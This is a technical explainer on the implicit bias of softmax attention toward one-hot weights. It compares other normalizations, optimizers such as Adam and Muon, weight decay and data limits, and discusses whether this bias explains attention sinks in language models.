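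The growth doesn't depend on fixing the contexts' vectors. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), these vectors also vary freely, but no finite set of output logits reaches the lowest possible loss if some tokens never follow some contexts.

The noisy-label argument therefore applies to choosing between plausible continuations, but not to ruling out impossible ones. If a head helps rule out impossible continuations, its gradient never reaches zero, and its attention could keep concentrating as it does under ordinary logistic loss. This is an extrapolation, because neither result on next-token prediction includes an attention layer trained together with its values.

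Thrampoulidis also assumes that the model can fit every context at once. This holds if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but the output layer of a large language model is far from meeting that condition. If the model can't lower the probability of all the impossible tokens at once without harming its other predictions, the best solution may be finite.

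Even a finite solution can be far from where training starts. Suppose that one token follows a context half the time and that the other half is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens. Every continuation is possible, so the gradient does reach zero, but only once the likely token's output logit is log 50,000, or about 10.8, above the rest. If a single head with two tokens had to produce that whole gap, starting from weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it would end with between 98 and 99 per cent of its attention on one of them. If there were only two possible answers, each correct half the time, the weights would stay at 0.55 and 0.45.

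## Is softmax itself responsible?

Softmax is only partly responsible. It divides its weights by their sum, which makes tokens compete, and it never produces a negative weight. In the value–softmax model with logistic loss, other functions with these two properties can also move all the attention onto one token, and some do it much faster than softmax.

### Attention without normalization

Raising a logit aᵢ has two effects. It increases exp(aᵢ) in the numerator of token i's weight, which adds an amount proportional to uᵢ to the score. It also increases the denominator, which shrinks every weight and subtracts an amount proportional to the average, ū. Together they give the factor uᵢ − ū in the equation for the logits.

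Without the denominator, the second effect disappears. If each weight is φ(aᵢ) for some function φ, the score is a weighted sum and the flow is

duᵢ/dt = γ φ(aᵢ)

daᵢ/dt = γ φ′(aᵢ) uᵢ

A logit now rises whenever its own token's projection is positive, regardless of the other tokens. Varre and colleagues simulated the sigmoid, φ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), and the weights did not become one-hot under either logistic or square loss. They report similar behaviour for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They attribute the difference from softmax to the missing comparison with the average.

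For the sigmoid with logistic loss, their equations lead to an exact answer that they don't give. Each token separately conserves the quantity

aᵢ + exp(aᵢ) − uᵢ²/2

This keeps the logits from falling below a fixed level, so every value projection continues to rise. Once the projections are large, the logits must be large too, and every weight approaches 1. In the earlier example with initial projections of 1 and −1, softmax drives the second token's weight to 0. With sigmoids, that weight dips from 0.50 to 0.43 while the token's projection is negative, then rises toward 1.

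ReLU weights have no upper limit, but they don't concentrate on one token. If three logits start at 1 and the projections at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights grow together and their ratio approaches 1.3 : 1.2 : 1.1. ReLU can permanently turn a token off if its projection starts below −1, because the logit reaches zero, where the gradient vanishes. This could leave only one token active, but whether each token stays active depends on its own starting point.

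Removing the denominator doesn't always prevent concentration, however. Suppose the weights are plain exponentials, exp(aᵢ), with logits that start at zero and the same three projections. The first token's weight then goes to infinity, while the other two stop at about 5.9 and 3.2, so the first token's share of the total approaches 100 per cent. Tian and colleagues found the same runaway growth in the simplest version of *JoMA*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats competition between tokens as the root cause of attention sinks, the tokens that collect most of a head's attention whatever the text, but in this example no token takes weight from another. The missing denominator therefore can't be the whole explanation for the sigmoid and ReLU results, because how steeply the weights grow with the logits also matters.

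### Other ways to normalize

To separate normalization from the exponential, Varre and colleagues replaced exp with a general increasing function f:

sᵢ = f(aᵢ)/F, with F = f(a₁) + … + f(aₚ)

The flow becomes

duᵢ/dt = γ f(aᵢ)/F

daᵢ/dt = γ (f′(aᵢ)/F)(uᵢ − ū)

The comparison with the average appears again. Only the speed factor f′(aᵢ)/F depends on the choice of f, and for the exponential it equals sᵢ.

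The proof for softmax used exp(−a) to remove this speed factor. The general version uses

G(a) = ∫₀ᵃ dv/f′(v)

which changes at the rate (γ/F)(uᵢ − ū). Subtracting the equations for two tokens removes the average, and the potential

Φ = (G(aᵢ) − G(aⱼ))(uᵢ − uⱼ)

then changes at the rate

dΦ/dt = (γ/F)[(uᵢ − uⱼ)² + (G(aᵢ) − G(aⱼ))(f(aᵢ) − f(aⱼ))]

Because f and G both increase, the last two brackets have the same sign, so Φ can't fall as long as F is positive. If the logits start at zero and the projections are distinct, the tokens keep their initial order forever. With f = exp, G(a) is 1 − exp(−a) and Φ is the potential from the softmax proof.

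The lemma proves only that the order is permanent. For example, f(a) = 1 + 1/(1 + exp(−a)) satisfies the lemma's conditions, but its values always lie between 1 and 2, so no token can have more than twice the weight of another. The weights can approach a one-hot limit only if f can make one weight negligible compared with another.

The plain sigmoid can also produce one-hot attention if its weights are divided by their sum. With two tokens, the trailing token's projection is always below the average by at least half the initial gap. This drives G of its logit, and so the logit itself, to minus infinity, and its sigmoid to 0. The leading token's sigmoid never falls below one half, so the normalized weights become one-hot. Without the division, both weights would have approached 1. Attention was also more concentrated with normalized weights in experiments with small transformers and in a comparison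 of two 7-billion-parameter language models.

### Dividing by the sum of the logits, or of their squares

Varre and colleagues also simulated two simpler choices of f. With f(x) = x, each weight is a logit divided by the sum of the logits. Attention did not become one-hot under logistic loss with this choice, but it could with f(x) = x². Both choices need nonzero starting logits, because all-zero logits would give 0/0.

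They describe the polarization for f(x) = x as typically insufficient, but the equations show that it can also overshoot. Multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change the weights, so gradient flow keeps the sum of the squared logits constant. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1 and projections of 1 and −1. The pair of logits moves along a circle from (1, 1) towards (1, −1). Halfway there, at (1.41, 0), the weights are exactly 1 and 0 and the loss is 0.15. Softmax gradients vanish at one-hot weights, but the gradient here doesn't, so the flow continues. The second weight turns negative, which means the head subtracts that token's value. The weights then pass 2 and −1 and grow without limit in opposite directions, while still summing to one.

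Squares keep the weights from turning negative. The sum of the squared logits, N, is again constant, and the weights follow

dsᵢ/dt = (4γ/N) sᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

which is the replicator equation, apart from the factor in front. The additional factor of sᵢ in the softmax version is gone.

The general lemma doesn't cover this case as stated, because x² isn't increasing for negative x, but the replicator equation gives a proof. If the weights start out equal and the projections are distinct, the same kind of argument as before shows that the order never changes. It also follows that log(s₁/sⱼ) grows at a rate of at least 4γδ/N, where δ is the smallest initial gap. With logistic loss the integral of γ is infinite, so the weights become one-hot.

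They also get there far sooner. For two tokens with lead d, softmax gives s₁s₂ = 1/(4 + d² − δ²), while squares give

s₁s₂ = ¼ exp(−2(d² − δ²)/N)

The table compares the two models for initial projections of 0.05 and −0.05. In the squared version, both logits start at 2, which makes N equal to 8, so the ratio of the weights initially changes at the same speed in both models.

| Weight on leader | Loss with softmax | Loss with squares |
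|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0044 | 0.0096 |
| 99% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 |
| 99.9% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0005 |

A one-hot limit is therefore possible without the exponential, which in this comparison delays the last stages of concentration. The effect also doesn't depend on softmax ignoring a constant added to every logit. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) mentions the squared version as "spherical softmax" and notes that it lacks this property.

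In simulations by Varre and colleagues, square loss produced no sparse solutions with any choice of f they tried.

### Adding a constant to the denominator

A milder change lets the weights sum to less than one:

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ)/(c + exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₚ))

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) credits the version with c = 1 to Miller (2023) and describes how OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS replaces the 1 with a learned constant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the constant acts like an extra token whose value vector is zero. It takes up weight but adds nothing to the output.

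With logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting c to 1 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. Lowering all three logits by 5 then reduces their total weight from 92 per cent to 7 per cent, but wouldn't change ordinary softmax weights. The ratios between the tokens' weights stay the same in both cases. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result is ordinary softmax multiplied by a sigmoid gate, which depends on the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the logarithm of c.

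A head with this gate can produce little or no output without putting its weight on a contentless token. Ran-Milo's theorem shows why that matters for a head that must output zero at most positions. The proof also covers any other attention whose weights sum to at least some positive amount and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. It doesn't cover unnormalized ReLU attention, and Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU head that solves the same task exactly with no weight on the first token at the unmarked positions. This result concerns what a head can compute, not which solution training tends to find.

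The constant does not remove the training bias when the head has something to output. The equations for the gaps between real tokens are the same, except that c is added to the sum of the exponentials. If the logits start at zero and the largest value projection is positive, the softmax argument still holds with logistic loss. The leader's logit and its advantage over every other token grow without limit, so c becomes negligible and the weights still approach one-hot.

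With one real token and c = 1, the formula reduces to the sigmoid. We can therefore think of sigmoid attention as normalizing each token's score against a separate constant instead of against the other tokens' scores.

### Exact zeros by construction

Softmax needs an infinite logit gap to produce a zero. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced, needs only a finite one. It returns the point closest to the logits among all weight vectors that are nonnegative and sum to one:

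sᵢ = max(aᵢ − τ, 0)

where the threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. Any token whose logit is below τ gets a weight of exactly zero. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, applied a more general family called α-entmax to attention:

sᵢ = max((α − 1)aᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

Sparsemax is the case α = 2, and softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. With two tokens, the weights become exactly one-hot once the logit gap reaches 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for α = 1.5. For the logits used before, the three functions give:

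| Function | Weights for logits 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1, 0, 0 |

Entmax can produce zero weights without any training. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced softmax with entmax in the final attention layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and left all its parameters unchanged. Irrelevant parts of the image immediately got zero weight because the function had changed, not because the logits had moved apart.

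The difference between a tiny weight and a zero also matters for computation. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) proves that skipping tokens with a total weight of ε, and rescaling the rest, changes the output by at most 2Bε, where B is the largest norm of any value vector. With softmax, ε is positive whenever a head skips any token, but with entmax it is zero if the head skips only tokens below the threshold.

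Sparsemax doesn't remove the training bias either. For tokens with positive weight, Martins and Astudillo's formula for its Jacobian again compares each token with an average, this time the plain average over those tokens. In the value–softmax model with sparsemax in place of softmax, two tokens therefore follow

d(a₁ − a₂)/dt = γ(u₁ − u₂)

d(u₁ − u₂)/dt = γ(a₁ − a₂)

as long as both have some weight. Each gap drives the other, as in softmax. Starting from equal logits and projections of 0.05 and −0.05, the logit gap reaches 1 when the score is 2.0 and the logistic loss is 0.13. At that loss, softmax would still have less than 60 per cent of the weight on the leader. With sparsemax, the second token is at exactly zero, and it stays there because neither its value nor its logit receives any further gradient.

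Sparsemax can reach exact one-hot weights even with square loss. From the same start, it does so in finite time for any target longer than about 2.0, while softmax stops with some weight on both tokens. The proof that the limit is interior relied on finite logits giving positive weights, which is true of softmax but not of sparsemax.

### Which properties matter, and which claims are proved?

For attention that sums to one, the comparison supports three requirements, although they aren't sufficient by themselves:

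- **Normalization** makes tokens compete. For the sigmoid, it decides between a one-hot limit and equal weights, and the equations prove this for two tokens. It isn't necessary for one token's share to approach 100 per cent, as the unnormalized exponentials show.
- **Positivity** stops the losing weights at zero. Varre and colleagues support this by simulating f(x) = x and f(x) = x², and the two calculations above confirm it for the starting points described.
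- **Trainable values** let a small lead grow. With fixed values, equally good tokens that start with equal weights stay tied.

Varre and colleagues prove the one-hot limit only for softmax with logistic loss. For other increasing functions, they prove that the order is permanent but rely on simulations to determine where the weights end up.

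## Which assumptions of the theory fail in a real transformer?

Most of the theory's assumptions fail in a real transformer. A transformer computes its logits and values from shared matrices, runs many heads in parallel, usually trains with Adam or a similar optimizer, and often uses weight decay. Some of these differences make attention concentrate long before it would in the value–softmax model, while others leave it spread over many tokens.

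### Values that serve many contexts

In a transformer, a token's value serves every position that attends to it, and those positions may need different things. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what happens to one position when training changes a shared value. Let αᵢⱼ be the weight that position i gives to token j, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i. A gradient step of size η on the value of token j changes the loss at position i by about

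−η αᵢⱼ Σᵣ αᵣⱼ (gᵢ·gᵣ)

where the sum runs over all positions r, including i itself. When gradients conflict, a position with less attention on the token can lose out. Suppose position i gives the token a weight of 0.3, another position gives it 0.9, and their gradients have length 1 and opposite directions. The step then raises the loss at position i by 0.18η.

Conflict of this kind can make attention concentrate sooner. Take two contexts that share the values of two tokens but have separate logits, and suppose that one context needs a high score and the other an equally low one. With a single target, both value projections rise during training, which lowers the loss even if attention doesn't change. With two opposed contexts, this common rise cancels out, and the loss can fall only as the contexts turn to different tokens. For value projections that start at 0.05 and −0.05, the gradient-flow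 equations give:

| Weight on the preferred token | Loss with one context | Loss with two opposed contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0044 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0011 |

The task requires different attention weights in these two contexts, but the weight in each doesn't have to fall on a single token. Weights of 90 and 10 per cent would be enough if the values grew larger.

Sharing values across positions can also stop attention before it reaches a single token. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a position's logits stop changing once all the tokens it attends to are equally helpful, while the values keep changing as long as any error remains. In the value–softmax model this happens only if the tokens start out tied, because the gaps between value projections never shrink. When other positions update the same values, they can close a gap. Agarwal and colleagues report that in small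 transformers trained on probabilistic inference, attention maps looked frozen while the predictions went on improving. A frozen map isn't enough to show that the tokens became equally helpful, however, because nearly one-hot weights also barely change. Agarwal and colleagues also simulated a single head with five tokens and random targets. Its attention sharpened within about 100 steps, but onto a few positions per query rather than one.

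### One vector for both the logit and the value

A transformer also computes a token's logit and its value from the same vector. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) studied a text classifier that computes both directly from a trainable embedding Eₛ for each word s. The word's attention logit is p·Eₛ, where p is the embedding of a special classification token, and its contribution to the answer is v·Eₛ, where v is fixed.

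They first take one large gradient step on all the embeddings. At a random start, attention is nearly uniform and the model is undecided about every text, so the step changes each word's embedding by about

(η/2) φₛ v

where φₛ is the number of times the word occurs in positive texts, minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens in the data. A word with 30 positive and 10 negative occurrences among 10,000 tokens has a φₛ of 0.002. The vector p hardly moves in this step, so the values pick up which words matter before the logits do.

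This affects which token attention concentrates on. In the value–softmax model, that depends mostly on chance. Here, each word's embedding receives gradients from every text that contains the word, and a large enough gradient step lets word counts outweigh the random initialization.

In the second stage, they freeze the word embeddings and train p by gradient flow, and its length goes to infinity. If its direction converges, p selects the informative word in each text with the largest possible margin, much as in the theory of Tarzanagh and colleagues. The proof assumes that every text contains exactly one informative word, which occurs with only one label, and that all other words are equally common with both labels. Some irrelevant words may still tie with the informative one unless a further condition holds.

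The theorem also assumes a very large first step and an embedding dimension that grows as the sixteenth power of that step's size. Even two texts of two words each would require more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real networks than the theorem. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues trained all the parameters of a two-layer attention model on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Words more typical of one label pushed the model's answer more strongly toward that label and tended to have higher attention logits.

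Because the word embeddings are frozen in the second stage, the theorem leaves out the feedback between attention weights and values. Varre and colleagues included this feedback in a simulation where one trainable matrix U supplies both the values and the logits, giving the output Uσ(Ua). With logistic loss, the attention weights became sparse in every dimension they tried. The tendency toward one-hot weights therefore doesn't depend on the logits and values being separate parameters, although this simulation still had only one target.

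### Several heads

The outputs of a layer's heads add up, so no head has to produce the whole score. Suppose H heads are trained on the same target in the value–softmax model. They all share one gradient factor γ, which shrinks as their combined score rises. Each head follows the same path as before, but the cumulative polarization grows only like (log t)/H. Every head still approaches one-hot attention, but much more slowly.

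For two tokens with initial value projections of 0.05 and −0.05, a single head puts 90 per cent of its attention weight on the leading token by the time the loss falls to 0.0044. With eight identical heads, each puts only 52 per cent on that token at the same loss, and wouldn't reach 90 per cent until the loss was about 10⁻¹⁹. Anything else in the network that can lower the loss, such as another layer, reduces the gradient to each head in the same way.

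Real heads start out different and can divide the work. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses when they do, using a task in which one token in each sequence carries a hidden signal and the others are noise. The model must output the signal token. Each head has one trainable vector k and gives a token with vector x the logit k·x. The values are fixed to the token vectors themselves, and the model averages the heads' outputs.

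In one version, the signal combines a constant direction with a second direction whose sign flips at random from sequence to sequence. With two heads and 10,000-dimensional vectors, both heads began to align with the constant direction at about time 1, but they didn't separate along the flipping direction until about time 10. Identical heads receive identical gradients, so the heads can separate only by amplifying the small random differences they started with. This takes time proportional to the logarithm of the dimension.

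When the signal has several directions of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and the weakest last. Each softmax head ends up learning a combination of directions rather than a single one. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the start of specialization becomes a sharp transition in high dimensions, and they support this with simulations and a heuristic argument.

They also found that ordinary softmax can't solve this task perfectly if the signal can have either sign. A head that attends to the positive version must still distribute its weight when the negative version appears, so it attends to noise. A trainable constant in the denominator lets a head turn off, and the error can then approach zero as the signal gets stronger. Trained models with this constant also focused more attention on the signal token. With fixed values and only one useful token per sequence,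 attention concentrates here because the task requires it. The model is more informative about the order in which heads learn than about any bias towards one token.

### Adam and Muon

Gradient flow leaves out the noise of small batches, but this may be its least important omission, and changing the optimiser makes a much bigger difference. Sagitova and colleagues proved that, in their model, stochastic gradient descent follows gradient flow closely if the learning rate is small enough for the batch size and the dimension, and their simulations were consistent with this.

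Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size. When gradients change slowly, every parameter moves at about the same speed, however small its gradient. Sign descent makes the speeds exactly equal by using only the sign of each gradient.

Sign descent removes half of the feedback in the value–softmax model. A token with more attention weight no longer receives larger value updates, so the gaps between value projections keep their initial size. But the logits no longer slow down either. With two tokens, the better token's logit grows at full speed even if its lead is tiny, and the other token's attention weight shrinks exponentially.

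Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients and sets all the nonzero singular values of the resulting matrix to one. In the value–softmax model, the gradient for the values has rank one, so Muon changes only the gradient's length. Tokens with more attention weight still get larger value updates, and the feedback remains. The table compares these rules without momentum, using the same two tokens as before. The Muon row assumes that the logits also take steps of fixed length.

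| Training rule | Loss when leader has 99% |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sign descent, target along one coordinate | 0.09 |
| Sign descent, target spread evenly over 64 coordinates | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Muon | 0.04 |

Sign descent gives two very different results because it depends on the choice of coordinates. If the target direction is spread over 64 coordinates, all 64 entries of each value vector move at full speed, and the score rises eight times as fast as it does when the target lies along a single coordinate. The value vectors then fit the task before attention has changed much. A rule like "Adam makes attention sparser" is therefore unlikely to hold in general. Real Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator, which slows the updates once the gradients become small enough.

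General theorems about Adam don't settle the question. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. They assumed logistic or similar losses, decaying learning rates and parameters that converge in direction. They showed that the limiting direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the size of the parameters. Size here means the largest absolute value of any entry for Adam without the small constant, and the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon.

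Softmax attention doesn't have this scaling property. Doubling logits of 1 and 0 changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12, so the weights don't scale by a common factor. If the same preferences still carried over to the key–query matrix, they would change how the head computes its logits but not which token it selects. In the earlier example of a diagonal matrix with the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1, the measures for Adam and Muon both favour (0.33, 0.33), which gives the same logit gap of 1 as the solutions that gradient descent favours.

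*Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about attention itself, for a one-layer model trained with Muon in two phases. The first phase trains only the output–value matrix, on contexts of a single token, where the attention weight is always one. The second trains only the key–query matrix, on the full data. The theorem assumes that the token vectors are all orthogonal, that every context contains the correct token at least as often as any other, and that some key–query matrix ranks the correct token first in every context.

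In the second phase, attention concentrates on the correct token. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the key–query matrix approaches the largest possible margin with an error of at most order (1 + log t)/√t. This bound shrinks by a factor of about 17 between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. The loss approaches its minimum much faster, with the excess shrinking roughly like exp(−c√t) for some positive constant c. However, the model's confidence in its predictions stays limited, because the first phase fixed how strongly each token predicts its successor.

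The values stay fixed in the second phase only because the procedure freezes them. Attention concentrates because one token is more useful than the rest, as in the other models with fixed values. The theorem of Wu, Yang and colleagues therefore shows that Muon can select tokens quickly, but it doesn't cover the case where Muon trains the values and the logits together.

The choice of optimiser also affects how evenly a model uses its heads. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared gradient flow with a simplified Muon on attention without softmax. From a small initialisation, gradient flow learned one head at a time, while simplified Muon learned all of them at once. They then trained two-layer softmax transformers with two heads per layer to continue cyclic number sequences, such as counting from 1 to 8 in steps of 2. The model trained with stochastic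 gradient descent relied more on one head and could also count in steps of −2, which were absent from its training data. The Muon model used both heads more equally and did poorly on the new step.

Dragutinović and colleagues didn't measure how concentrated each head was. But learning heads one by one seems to depend on gradient descent, so the sequence that Sagitova and colleagues describe may not occur in models trained with Muon.

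### Weight decay

Practitioners often add weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. In its simplest form, this is equivalent to adding the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The equations of Varre and colleagues contain no such term, and adding one can either produce or prevent the one-hot limit.

The output of the value–softmax model is β = Vs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of Vs is at most ‖V‖‖s‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. The values therefore need a norm of at least

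‖V‖ ≥ ‖β‖/‖s‖

and they attain this minimum when each value vector is a multiple of β, in proportion to its token's weight. The length of s is largest when attention is one-hot, so decay on the values favours a single token. Decay on the logits does the opposite, since one-hot weights need infinite logits.

For two tokens, we can weigh the two effects exactly. Let λ be the strength of the decay on the values and μ its strength on the logits. The cheapest way to produce an output of length c with a logit gap of g costs

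(λc²/2)(1 + 1/cosh g) + μg²/4

If c² is at most μ/λ, the cost is lowest at g = 0, where attention is uniform. Above that threshold, the lowest cost is at a finite gap, so one token leads but the other keeps some weight. With equal decay on values and logits, the results are:

| Length of output | Cheapest weight on leading token |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 98% |

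If weight decay applies only to the values, widening the gap between logits always lowers the regularized loss, so nothing stops attention from becoming one-hot. If it applies only to the logits, training with logistic loss eventually makes attention uniform again. As the values grow and the loss falls, the gradient that separates the logits fades, but decay continues to pull them together. Weight decay penalizes some attention weightings more than others that fit the data equally well, so the concentration it causes is no longer an implicit bias.

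In a real transformer, weight decay acts on the weight matrices and only indirectly on the logits and values. One change to the key–query matrix can widen the logit gap in thousands of contexts at once, so a wide gap may incur a much smaller decay penalty than this calculation suggests.

AdamW, the usual form of weight decay in large models, also works differently from a penalty on squared parameters. Gronich and Vardi cite an earlier result that if AdamW converges, the point it reaches satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with a limit on the largest parameter. In the value–softmax model, such a limit doesn't favour any attention weighting. If every value vector equals β, the output is β for any weights, and no other value vectors that produce β have a smaller largest entry. The limit does keep the logits finite, which rules out exactly one-hot attention.

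### A limited amount of data

The value–softmax model has no data set, so it can't show how much data a model needs before its attention becomes sparse. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated this amount for a head that must copy the token before each position. The sequences are random, so attention to any other position is useless.

Their theory assumes that the weights are random with a bell-shaped distribution and works out which attention pattern is most probable once the model has seen P training sequences, rather than following training step by step. The data make the copying pattern more probable. The assumed distribution favours small weights, much as weight decay does, and so favours patterns that need only small logits. With little data, the distribution has the stronger effect, and softmax attention stays uniform even though uniform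 attention can't solve the task.

In the setting Lavie and colleagues examined, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 sequences, and the loss drops abruptly. Attention without softmax instead learns to attend to all positions equally, reaches a plateau, and then moves gradually towards the copying pattern. They confirmed the predicted transition by sampling from the distribution of weights and by training networks with Adam.

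The value–softmax model has no such threshold. Its attention starts moving towards one token as soon as training begins, however small that token's initial lead. The jump also appears across separate models trained on different amounts of data, not during the training of a single model. And since copying requires attention to a single token, the result concerns how much data a model needs to find a sparse solution, not whether training prefers a sparse solution to an equally good one that spreads attention evenly.

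### When the helpful direction changes

Varre and colleagues name a key limitation of their proofs, which assume that the gradient direction is fixed. Their simulations of poorly conditioned regression relaxed this assumption but still had a single fixed target. In a transformer, the direction that lowers the loss can change as other layers learn.

If the helpful direction changes, another token could in principle take over. Suppose one of two tokens has 90 per cent of the weight when the change happens, and the other token's value is better in the new direction. Under logistic loss, the exact solution for unequal starting logits then applies, and the second token takes over only if its value is better by more than 2.67. If the first token has 99 per cent of the weight, the second needs an advantage of more than 9.85. Attention that concentrates early can therefore stay on a token that is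 no longer the best.

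## Does this bias explain attention sinks?

Polarization is probably not the main cause of most attention sinks in language models. It can explain why a head puts all its weight on one token when a more even spread would also work, but it also makes that token's value vector grow, while sink tokens typically have unusually small value vectors. Their small size fits better with explanations in which a head attends to the sink so that it outputs almost nothing.

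### Sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is usually the first token of the text, which is often a start marker. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. By that measure, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one. The figure is still 91 per cent when the text consists of random tokens. It drops to zero when one token repeats throughout, because every position, including the first, then has the same vector.

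Massive activations often accompany sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in a language model's internal vectors can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, these entries occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values barely change with the input, and they work like constants built into the model.

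The first token's keys and values are small even though its vector is huge. This is possible in Llama models because they rescale each token's vector before computing keys and values from it. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is small but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough to give the first token the largest logit.

### The same target at every position

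A common suggestion is that heads use sinks to add a constant vector to every position, but Varre and colleagues object that attention spread over several tokens could also produce a constant. They extend the value–softmax model to explain why training would still concentrate attention on one token. In the extended model, each of T positions has its own logits, all positions share the same value vectors, and the logistic loss trains every position to produce an output along the same direction β*. If the logits start at zero, all the positions follow the same path, and their attention becomes one-hot on the same token.

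That token is the one with the largest initial value projection, which could be anywhere in the text, so the model doesn't explain why sinks tend to form at the first token. Causal masking might explain it. In most language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so more positions use the early tokens. If all values and logits start at zero, position t gives a weight of 1/t to each token it can see. In a text of 13 tokens, the first token's value then grows about 1.5 times as fast as the second's at the start of training, and 41 times as fast as the last's.

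Attention also concentrates slowly in the extended model, because the values receive gradients from all T positions but each logit receives them from only one. The logits therefore learn at 1/T the speed of the values. With ten positions and the two tokens used in earlier examples (initial value projections of 0.05 and −0.05), the loss has fallen to about 10⁻⁹ by the time the leading token has 90 per cent of the weight. A real transformer can avoid this delay, because a single change to the query or key matrix can raise the first token's logit at every position.

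A more basic problem is that the model has only one text. In a language model, the ordinary tokens differ from text to text, so a head that spreads its attention over them produces a different output each time. If the head needs a constant output, a start marker that appears in every text may be the only reliable source. In that case, a sink works better than even attention, and an implicit bias isn't needed to choose between them.

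### The induction experiment

Varre and colleagues tested their explanation on a task that calls for an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. Each 13-token sequence consisted of a start marker, a run of random tokens, and a cue that stood for one of the random tokens. The model had to predict the token that had followed the cued one. For example, if the random tokens were k, q, m and r and the cue stood for q, the correct prediction was m. The cue was either the same token again or a separate symbol, and separate symbols typically led to fewer sinks.

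The models were causal transformers with two layers and one, two, four or eight heads per layer. The researchers trained them on 100,000 sequences for ten epochs, with several learning rates and five random seeds, and kept only the runs with an induction accuracy above 95 per cent. They counted a head as a sink head if its attention weight on the start marker averaged more than 90 per cent at the positions where the next token was random. They examined only the second layer, because first-layer heads typically attended to the previous token.

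They compared six attention functions:

- softmax
- the sigmoid
- two functions built on ELU + 1, a smooth function that is always positive
- plain dot products, which can be negative
- dot products of queries and keys that first pass through small networks, which can also be negative

Every attention function except softmax was tested both with and without normalization. The functions that were both positive and normalized consistently produced more sink heads than the others. This agrees with the value–softmax model, where normalization and positivity both matter.

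The choice of loss mattered just as much. The total loss was

L = L_induction + λ L_random

where L_random is the average loss on the random tokens. With λ = 0.2, sinks formed, and they were more common in models without explicit position information. With λ = 0, the heads mostly duplicated one another and almost no sinks formed with any attention function.

The result for λ = 0 is consistent with polarization. In the last layer, a head's output at a random token affects only the prediction made there. If the loss excludes that prediction, the output there receives no gradient that could polarize the head's attention.

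But the experiment doesn't single out polarization as the cause either. The best prediction for a random token gives every possible token the same probability. An induction head that copies something into that position makes the prediction worse, so the head should output nothing, or at least nothing that depends on the text. If sinks form because they let a head do this, we would also expect one when λ is 0.2 but not when λ is 0. Moreover, the theorem predicts one-hot attention only when the loss keeps pushing the output further without end, and equal probabilities are a finite target.

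*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports the same dependence on the loss in an eight-layer softmax transformer. The first token received an average of 31.6 per cent of the attention when the loss covered every position and 4.9 per cent when it covered only the final answer, though the model retrieved the right answer about equally often in both cases. The three runs with the full loss varied widely, at 46, 9 and 41 per cent, so a loss at every position made large sinks possible but didn't guarantee them.

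### Sinks as an off switch

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers with a single head on sequences of characters. Each character usually depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The feedforward layer learned the Shakespeare probabilities and the head learned to copy. At non-trigger characters, where there was nothing to copy, the head put its weight on the start token, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence.

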